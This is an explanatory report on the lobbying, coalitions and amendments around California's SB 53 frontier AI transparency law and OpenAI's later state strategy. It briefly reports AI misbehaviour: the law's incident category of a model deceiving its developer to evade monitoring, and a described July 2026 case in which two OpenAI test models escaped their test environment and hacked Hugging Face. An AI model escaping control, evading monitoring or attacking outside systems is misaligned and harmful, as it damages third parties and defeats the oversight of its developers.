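# Lobbying and spending over California's SB 53, the 2025 frontier AI transparency law

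## The two bills and how California records lobbying

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Exactly a year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's first and much broader attempt. AI companies, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups tried to shape SB 53. California requires organisations that lobby to report their spending, but as one total per quarter rather than by bill, so it is hard to tell how much each one spent on SB 53.

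### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis comparing the two bills, describes SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols that included cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut down the whole system, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and updated the definition of a covered model.

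The shutdown duty applied only to models that a developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

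Newsom opened the Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His first main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His second was that the bill applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He did not reject regulation itself, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted if it was based on evidence.

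Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to supply that evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust, but verify". *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, acknowledges that the group endorsed no particular bill.

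The report recommended that developers disclose the risks of their models and what they do about them, and that the state combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. It suggested that whistleblower protection might extend to dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own policy but no law. The group also stressed independent evaluation and cautioned against using company size to decide which developers are covered, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

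### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as Newsom signed it, sorts companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

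The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

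Every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures its unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and how it handles risks from its own internal use of a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach", because the bill prescribes no standards and requires companies only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. But the state can seek a penalty if a company does not follow its published framework.

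The other duties are these:

- **Transparency reports.** Any frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- **Internal use.** Large frontier developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
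- **Incident reports.** Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incidents include a model that deceives its developer in order to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, where the deception materially raises catastrophic risk.
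- **Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not silence or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal channel.

The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of them every year.

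Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. The act also creates a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, preferably housed within the University of California. That part takes effect only if the Legislature funds it.

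SB 53 addresses Newsom's complaint about stringency in the veto message but does very little about his complaint about size. It has no shutdown requirement, ban on release, auditor or new board. But it keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds the kind of revenue test the Working Group had cautioned against. The Legislature partly concedes the point about size in the act's findings, where it acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year. The most likely reading is that Newsom cared more about how heavy the obligations were than about which companies bore them.

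### The bill's passage

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. On 28 May, the Senate voted 37 to 0 for a smaller bill than the one Newsom eventually signed. Wiener expanded it with amendments on 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group's report. The last amendments, on 5 September, narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 12 September, the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

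The final tally in the Assembly vote was 59 to 7, with 14 members absent or not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a bill-tracking page that reproduces the official history, which cites page 3432 of the Assembly's journal. Some accounts give 45 to 7, a count taken before voting ended.

### Who has to report lobbying

California's lobbying disclosure rules are based on the Political Reform Act, which voters adopted by initiative in 1974. The Fair Political Practices Commission interprets and enforces the act. The Secretary of State receives the filings and publishes them on its Cal-Access website. The tests below come from the commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019). "Direct contact" means speaking or writing to legislators, other state officials or certain of their staff to influence a decision.

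| Filer | Who qualifies | Registration | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist | An employee who spends at least a third of paid time in a month on direct contact, or a contractor who earns $2,000 in a month for it | Form 604 | Form 615 |
| Lobbying firm | A business that lobbies for paying clients | Form 601 | Form 625 |
| Lobbyist employer | An organisation that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm | Form 603 for an in-house lobbyist, Form 602 to authorise a firm | Form 635 |
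| $5,000 filer | An organisation with neither lobbyist nor firm that spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions | None | Form 645 |

These thresholds leave much ordinary persuasion outside the system. A chief executive who calls a few senators does not become a lobbyist, and neither does an unpaid volunteer. A company's technical expert can also brief a legislator without becoming a lobbyist if the company's registered lobbyist is in the room, because the rules do not count that as direct contact by the expert.

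Lobbyists and lobbying firms must register within ten days of qualifying and renew at the end of every even-numbered year. A company that only hires an outside firm signs an authorisation, which the firm files with its own registration. The California Secretary of State's *Lobbying Disclosure* lists such a client as a "nonregistered lobbyist employer", but the company still has to report its spending every quarter.

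Reports are due one month after each quarter ends, on 30 April, 31 July, 31 October and 31 January. SB 53's September amendments, final votes and signing all fell in the third quarter of 2025, so employers did not have to disclose what they had spent on the final stage of lobbying until a month after Newsom signed the bill.

### What a quarterly report shows

On Form 635, a lobbyist employer reports its spending in four categories, along with the total. The Fair Political Practices Commission's sample form is for an invented trade group, the California Care Providers' Association, which spends $116,556.96 in one quarter. It pays $62,021.04 to its own lobbyists and $9,000 to a lobbying firm. It spends another $12,616.80 on "activity expenses", which are payments that benefit officials or their families, such as meals and receptions. The remaining $32,919.12 is "other payments to influence",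 a broad category that includes overheads, advertising, research, public campaigns and the pay of other staff who spend at least a tenth of their time on lobbying.

At the top of the same form, the association lists what it lobbied on: AB 12, AB 58, AB 268, SB 243, SB 441 and one regulation. The form does not break down spending by item, so the association could have spent nearly everything on one bill and made a single telephone call about each of the others. It also has no space for the association's position, so a reader cannot tell whether the association supported or opposed AB 12. Employers may list only bills they "actively lobbied", meaning that someone communicated directly with an official about the bill on their behalf, or had instructions to. They must leave out bills they only monitored.

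The specimen also identifies bills by number alone. California reuses bill numbers in each two-year legislative session, so a search for "SB 53" returns filings about unrelated bills, which can be distinguished only by the dates on the reports. This can cause errors in comparisons with SB 1047. Wiener introduced his SB 53 in January 2025, so an employer that listed both SB 1047 and "SB 53" in 2024 was lobbying on a different SB 53. Employers may also describe a bill in words without giving its number, and a search by number will miss those filings.

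The $9,000 that the invented association pays its lobbying firm appears again on the firm's Form 625 as money received, so anyone who adds employers' and firms' reports together counts it twice. Cumulative figures for lobbyists and firms generally run from the start of the two-year session, so those in a 2024 report can include amounts from 2023. Regular dues to a genuine trade association do not count as payments to influence legislation, so a technology company can help fund an association's lobbying through its dues without that money appearing in its own total.

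Some filings are not online, because a first-time employer that spends less than $2,500 in every category files only on paper, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission. The state randomly audits 25% of registered lobbying organisations in each cycle, according to Alliance for Justice (2023), which advises nonprofits on the rules. Fines for late reports are small. In 2026 the commission fined Creative Artists Agency $300 for failing to file an employer report on time in the 2025–26 session, and Charlotte's Web $425 over a late report by a company registered for the 2019–20 session.

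Cal-Access is hard to search. *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years* (Lathan, 2026) reported that it has had no significant redesign since the early 2000s. A 2016 law called for a replacement within three years. The projected cost has reached $92 million, and the Secretary of State's office missed its latest deadline, 16 November 2026, and moved the launch to 16 February. According to the California Secretary of State's *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System (CARS) Go-Live Updates*, the new site will carry over the old filings and let people search them in plain language instead of by form.

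### Letters, registrations and contributions

Accounts of who "lobbied" on a bill often mix records that measure different things. The easiest to find is the list of supporters and opponents at the end of a committee analysis, which records positions. Taking a position requires little more than writing a letter, and many groups that do so are well below the registration thresholds. The list for SB 53 includes both Anthropic, a frontier developer, and a single laboratory at New York University, but it does not show which supporters paid a lobbyist. It can also be out of date. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of 11 September 2025 that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the previous week's amendments.

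A lobbying registration shows an organisation's lobbyist or lobbying firm, its general interests and the agencies it plans to approach. Organisations register for a whole session, often before a given bill exists, so evidence of work on SB 53 has to come from the quarterly reports. A company that lobbies hard on a bill but never sends the committee a letter will appear in those reports but not in the committee's analysis.

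Campaign contributions go to candidates and their committees. Lobbyist employers disclose contributions of $100 or more in a separate part of Form 635, outside the grand total. If a campaign report already covers a contribution, they need only name the committee that filed it. In the specimen, the association gives the name and number of its political action committee but no amounts. The amounts are in the committee's own campaign filings, which record who received the money and when but do not link it to a bill.

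## Who supported and opposed SB 53

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published the fullest public list of positions on SB 53 with its analysis of 11 September 2025, the day before the Assembly passed the bill. The list has 56 entries in support, but Encode, a youth-led nonprofit that works on AI policy, appears under three names, so there are 54 distinct supporters. The nine organisations that opposed the bill or asked for changes are all business or trade associations. Four of them were listed as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if Wiener made the changes they wanted.

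| Position | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Sponsors | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action |
| Support: unions | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, District Council of Iron Workers |
| Support: children and families (examples) | Common Sense Media, Children's Advocacy Institute, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
| Support: AI safety (examples) | Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, Center for Human-Compatible AI, The Midas Project |
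| Support: AI companies (examples) | Anthropic, Elicit, Scorecard |
| Oppose | Business Software Association, Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
| Oppose unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Insights Association, TechNet |

OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are not on the list, but GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* described Meta and OpenAI as among the "largest and most vocal opponents" of SB 53.

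A company missing from the register could still have lobbied in private or left the public argument to a trade association. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which both count some of the large AI companies as members, urged Newsom to veto the bill, according to Lima-Strong (2025), *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. But an association represents many companies, so its position is weak evidence of what any one of them wanted.

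### The coalition behind the bill

Child-safety groups joined AI safety groups in supporting SB 53, although the law addresses catastrophic risk and has no provisions about children. More than 20 technology and youth-safety organisations wrote to Governor Newsom in support of the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, and told him that children might be safer today if similar guardrails had existed when social media began. Encode was one of the main organisers of that coalition.

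Other supporters had an interest in CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), a press release from the sponsor's parent organisation, put CalCompute ahead of the safety rules in its description of the law. The University of California, which also supported the bill, is the preferred host for the cluster. Labour organisations get three of the 14 seats on the consortium that will plan it. These interests don't prove why any of the groups supported the bill, but they help explain why a bill about AI catastrophes drew such a broad coalition.

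The two sides changed little over the summer. In its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the same three sponsors. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress already opposed the bill, and CalChamber and a group of technology associations were asking for amendments. The main change was Anthropic's endorsement of the bill in September.

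### Anthropic

SB 1047 had split the industry's leaders, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked Wiener for substantial changes. After he made many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings". It liked the bill's central idea, but worried that the required tests would be too rigid and would soon be out of date.

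Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments and four days before the Assembly vote. It said SB 53 relied on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates". It also argued that SB 53 would write into law what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were already doing voluntarily. It said that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as competition grew.

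Anthropic had three reservations:

- The threshold of 10^26 computing operations was an acceptable start but might miss some powerful models.
- Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.
- Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

Anthropic endorsed the bill even though the September amendments had just taken away the Attorney General's power to revise the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

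Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. By its own account, Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the law would require little change from it and would mainly bind competitors that might otherwise stop publishing theirs. This gave Anthropic a commercial interest in the bill, but it is also the usual argument for regulating an industry in which careful companies fear that careless ones will undercut them.

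### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI openly opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government.

It was less direct about SB 53. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer sent Newsom a three-page letter. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked the state to consider a frontier developer compliant with California's requirements if it did either of these things:

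- signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models
- made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies could more easily bear. The letter does not mention SB 53 by name and refers only to requirements "being contemplated in California", but the bill was then before the Assembly and would create requirements of this kind.

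The proposal would have suited OpenAI very well, because the company would have complied with California's law almost at once. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the EU code, and that it had formally committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on evaluating its models. A developer would have complied by making such a commitment, and Lehane did not propose that the state check whether the developer was keeping to it.

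Lehane's best argument was that federal bodies can run tests that a state cannot, including ones that need sensitive information and national security expertise. This argument mostly does not apply to SB 53, because the bill did not have California test any models. Lehane also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act. OpenAI (2025) explained the comparison in a post the next day, saying that the 1970 law had made housing much harder to build because nobody understood its wider effects.

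The signed act gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard in place of the state's reporting rules, but only if that standard is at least as strict. It does not allow the same for the EU code. Lima-Strong reported that OpenAI said it was pleased with this "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI's spokesperson added the caveat "if implemented correctly".

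Sources disagree on whether all this amounts to opposition. Kwon said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments about harmonising it with other standards, according to The Decoder. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited a Politico report that neither OpenAI nor Meta had publicly opposed the bill. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that the company had lobbied against it. The letter supports a description between the two, because OpenAI did not ask Newsom or the Legislature to kill the bill but did ask for an exemption that would have removed most of its effect on the company.

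### Meta and Google

Meta also opposed SB 1047. It argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify.

The evidence that Meta opposed SB 53 is thin. GovTech's article cites the letter to Newsom to support its description of OpenAI as an opponent, but it cites no letter or statement from Meta. It mentions the millions that technology companies had put into political committees, but that money was for elections and does not show Meta's position on the bill. GigaLaw's *California Law Requires AI Companies to Disclose Safety Protocols* refers to a "lobbying battle" with OpenAI and Meta, but it also does not say what Meta asked for.

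After the signing, a Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. KQED took this as a sign that other AI developers had "got behind" Wiener's effort, which overstates Meta's support, since praising a law after it passes is much easier than helping to pass it. No Meta statement for or against SB 53 from before the signing can be confirmed, so "vocal opponent" is also a poor description, though the company may well have lobbied to weaken the bill.

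Even less is known about Google. It also opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but the committee's register lists no position from it on SB 53, and Lima-Strong's account of the industry's reaction to the law includes no comment from the company.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the patchwork argument

Andreessen Horowitz, among the most prominent opponents of SB 1047, criticized SB 53 more openly than any of the large AI developers did. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, told Reuters that the bill's biggest danger was that it set a precedent for states to lead in regulating a national market. In a statement that GovTech reprinted, he predicted "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to navigate. After the bill was signed, he acknowledged that it had some thoughtful provisions for startups but still objected that it regulated how companies develop AI.

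SB 53 alone puts little burden on startups, because most of its duties fall on large frontier developers. McCune's argument therefore depends on what other states do. New York's legislature had already passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, and a company subject to both would have needed two sets of procedures. The Assembly committee set out the differences. New York would have required incident reports within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and protected contractors as well as employees who blew the whistle. Its fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with California's $1 million.

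Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state rules, but said that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Wiener's bill partly addressed concerns about a patchwork by preventing Californian cities and counties from adding their own frontier AI rules and by allowing for equivalent federal standards, but it did nothing about differences between states. The two sides mainly disagreed about what to do while Congress failed to act, and the case against a patchwork is much stronger when a federal law is close.

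### Who did the lobbying

The people who lobbied legislators on SB 53 are harder to identify than the organisations. The committee's register lists no lobbyists or lobbying firms, and press coverage mostly quotes executives: Lehane at OpenAI, McCune at Andreessen Horowitz, and Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic. Clark said after the signing that Anthropic had worked with Wiener to bring the industry into the discussions. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) called Lehane the company's top lobbyist and reported that OpenAI lobbyists had "substantial input" into the California and New York laws.

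None of these job titles makes a person a lobbyist under California's rules. No registered in-house lobbyist or outside firm can be confirmed to have worked on SB 53 for OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic or the bill's sponsors.

### The Encode subpoenas

In early August 2025, while the bill was still in the Assembly, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 53, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. OpenAI was then in litigation with Elon Musk, one of its founders, and Encode had filed a brief in that case opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure.

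Calvin went public in October. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had arrived with the subpoena at dinner time, and that the delay in speaking out was meant to avoid distracting from SB 53. The subpoena covered documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

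Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties that had a competing commercial interest, and that Encode's funding raised legitimate questions. According to Fortune (2025), he said subpoenas were a normal way to gather information in any lawsuit, and he published an excerpt to show what OpenAI had requested. He also said using a sheriff's deputy to deliver them was standard procedure.

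Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, which also supported SB 53, reported receiving a subpoena nearly identical to Encode's. According to The Decoder, it demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk was funding the group, the answer would have been no.

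The Musk case is a plausible reason for OpenAI to ask who funded its critics, but a much weaker reason to demand their correspondence with lawmakers. That does not prove that OpenAI meant to hinder the campaign for SB 53, which passed anyway. But Encode had only about three policy staff, and a broad request for documents in the last weeks of a legislative session would have been a real burden on them whatever OpenAI intended.

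### OpenAI's state strategy in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was urging other states to pass AI safety laws. Lehane called the plan "reverse federalism": since Congress was deadlocked, large states would copy one another's laws until they amounted to a national standard. He told Bordelon that the model was data privacy, where industry lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states. He said regulation was coming in California, New York and Illinois anyway, but it was not yet settled what kind. Bordelon noted that the laws OpenAI favoured were generally more permissive than those AI safety advocates wanted, with few penalties and little new liability.

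OpenAI's endorsements of two Illinois bills show both sides of the strategy. In April it backed SB 3444, which would have limited when people could sue AI developers over large-scale harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer would have qualified for protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. In May OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which combined disclosure rules like California's with mandatory outside audits. Wiener had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 eight months earlier. Even Calvin told Politico that the endorsement was a pleasant surprise.

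OpenAI wanted the states to regulate only some parts of AI safety. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that state rules should all include published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned states against adding much else, and against taking on national security risks or highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts should handle. OpenAI's August 2025 letter had also sought one set of rules for the whole country, but OpenAI now accepted California's law as part of the template instead of asking for a way around it.

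In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the act, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, which would require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

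Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller competitors, though he added that the safeguards might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had written that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

In September 2026, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That fairly describes OpenAI's position in 2026, but not its position while the Legislature was considering the bill. In the same post, he endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

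California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political committee that wanted Congress to override state AI laws (Stan, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, 2026).

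## What the amendments changed and who had asked for it

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 changes that had narrowed SB 53 since July. Trade groups had asked for several of them in writing, but their letters do not account for some of the biggest changes, such as the removal of the outside audit requirement.

### The July and September versions

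The July version compared here is the one the Assembly committee approved on 16 July. After Wiener's amendments of 8 July, the bill still had no audit requirement or revenue threshold, and the size of the fines was blank. The committee proposed adding all three and Wiener agreed, so some of what he gave up in September had been in the bill for only about seven weeks.

He cut the bill back in at least two steps. By 2 September the revenue threshold was already $500 million, but the committee's floor analysis of that version still described the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered and the protection for contractors. He had removed both provisions by 5 September.

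| Provision | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $100 million | More than $500 million, counting affiliates |
| Frontier developers below the threshold | No duties | Basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower rules |
| Changing who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
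| Maximum fine | $10,000 to $1 million by seriousness, and $10 million for repeats of the worst violations | $1 million for any violation |
| Time to correct a mistake | 30 days for a first minor violation | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and outside firms working on risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Risk assessments of models used in-house | Published online | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
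| City and county rules on catastrophic risk | Allowed | Barred if adopted since 1 January 2025 |

Under the dropped audit requirement, an auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer had followed its published safety protocol and pointed out any parts too vague to check. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to its records, and the Attorney General would have received a summary. The state can still fine a company that breaks its own framework, but it now has to learn of the breach another way, such as from an employee. Outsiders are less likely to come forward because, as the committee noted, auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, lost whistleblower protection. Employees who do not work on safety incidents lost it too. California's general whistleblower law still protects those employees if they report lawbreaking, but not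 if they report something dangerous but legal.

The higher revenue threshold moved developers earning between $100 million and $500 million from the full set of duties to a short one. But the September version also gave some duties to companies that had none under the July version, such as one with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the main duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

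The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million limit in the July version applied only to a company that had knowingly created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe more than once. The limit for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. For an unknowing and harmless breach, such as publishing a report late, the limit was $10,000. The act has a single limit of $1 million, so the maximum for minor breaches rose a hundredfold. A late report is unlikely to bring a fine near $1 million, because the fine must reflect the severity of the violation.

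The July version would have let the Attorney General change the threshold by regulation. Removing that power made the law slower to update. If training methods improve so much that dangerous models need fewer than 10^26 operations, the Legislature will have to pass a new law to cover them.

The public also lost access to developers' assessments of the models they use in-house. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to the summaries of these assessments it receives, and its annual report covers safety incidents, not them. The bar on local rules prevents cities such as San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, from adding their own requirements on catastrophic risk.

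Developers have fewer incidents to report, too. The July 2025 version of the bill would have made them report any theft of model weights and the first time a model crossed a danger threshold that its developer had set. They now have to report theft only if it leads to death or injury, and they no longer have to report crossing a threshold. The July version also covered a loss of control that damaged property, so it might have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face.

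Some descriptions of the bill still included outdated provisions. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the final version reprinted a statement from Wiener's office that the Attorney General could adjust who was covered. USSC's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer from an Australian research centre, repeated it. Any account that gives SB 53 a maximum penalty of $10 million is also describing the July version.

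### What the trade groups asked for

CalChamber and other technology trade groups sent Wiener detailed requests on 12 July. In September CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote again, thanking him for "meaningful improvements" but still opposing the bill unless it was amended further. They objected to the revenue threshold, the unclear duties when someone else modifies a model, the quarterly reports on in-house use, the whistleblower rules, the penalties and the lack of a 60-day right to cure (time to fix a violation before facing a fine). The September letter did not change the text, because it responded to the final amendments, made on 5 September.

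The table compares the main requests in both letters with the California Legislature's final text.

| Request | Result | What the act does |
|---|---|---|
| Do not require protocols "in specific detail" | Granted | Asks companies to describe their approach |
| Do not let the Attorney General redefine who is covered | Granted | Leaves changes to the Legislature |
| Simplify the overlapping definitions of risk | Granted | Folds "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" |
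| Rely on model cards, the documents companies already publish about their models | Partly granted | Keeps the transparency report but allows it to be part of a model card |
| Penalise false statements only if intentional or reckless | Partly granted | Exempts statements that were both reasonable and in good faith |
| Allow more time to investigate incidents | Partly granted | Keeps the 15-day deadline but allows amended reports |
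| Cover models by risk, not by the developer's size | Mostly refused | Keeps the revenue threshold, with lighter duties below it |
| End a developer's duties when others substantially modify its model | Refused | Has no such rule |
| Allow companies to redact any confidential information | Refused | Allows redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security |
| Leave whistleblowers to existing law | Refused | Keeps special rules for frontier developers |
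| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | Refused | Gives no correction period |

The amendments match the groups' requests most closely in the definition of catastrophic risk. In July the groups asked for six exclusions: blackmail, theft by deception, federal operations, publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and cyber threats. The final act excludes lawful federal activity, information that is already public, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, none of which the July version excluded. The definition still covers extortion, theft by false pretence and cyberattacks if a model commits them without meaningful human oversight. Three matches from a list of six are good evidence that the drafters used the letter or heard the same requests from someone else.

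Wiener went further than the groups had asked and removed contractors altogether. The groups had objected to calling contractors "employees" because this might cause confusion about their legal status elsewhere. They had suggested the term "covered person", which would have included both employees and contractors.

The groups had asked for 60 days to correct violations. The committee gave them 30 days for a first minor violation, but the September version removed that allowance, leaving them worse off than in July. The amendments had therefore worsened the problem behind their complaint that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million.

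The groups' objection to quarterly reports was weaker, because a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The groups also quoted the Working Group's advice to be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities. That advice concerned information that might reach attackers before anyone could fix the problem, whereas SB 53 requires confidential summaries. The summaries could leak from the state office, but the quoted passage does not show that the Working Group opposed such reports.

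### The argument over company size

The groups had better support on the revenue threshold, since they could quote the Working Group's warning that such thresholds could miss small developers. In the same passage, the Working Group also warned that the thresholds could catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

SB 53 avoids catching those companies because its revenue threshold applies only to companies that train frontier models. A bank with billions in revenue has no duties under the act if it only uses someone else's model. The act can still miss small developers, but only partly because of the revenue threshold. It also exempts any company, whatever its revenue, whose model is dangerous but was trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model. The three groups wrote that SB 53 covered frontier models only if their developers had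 at least $500 million in revenue, but smaller frontier developers also have some duties.

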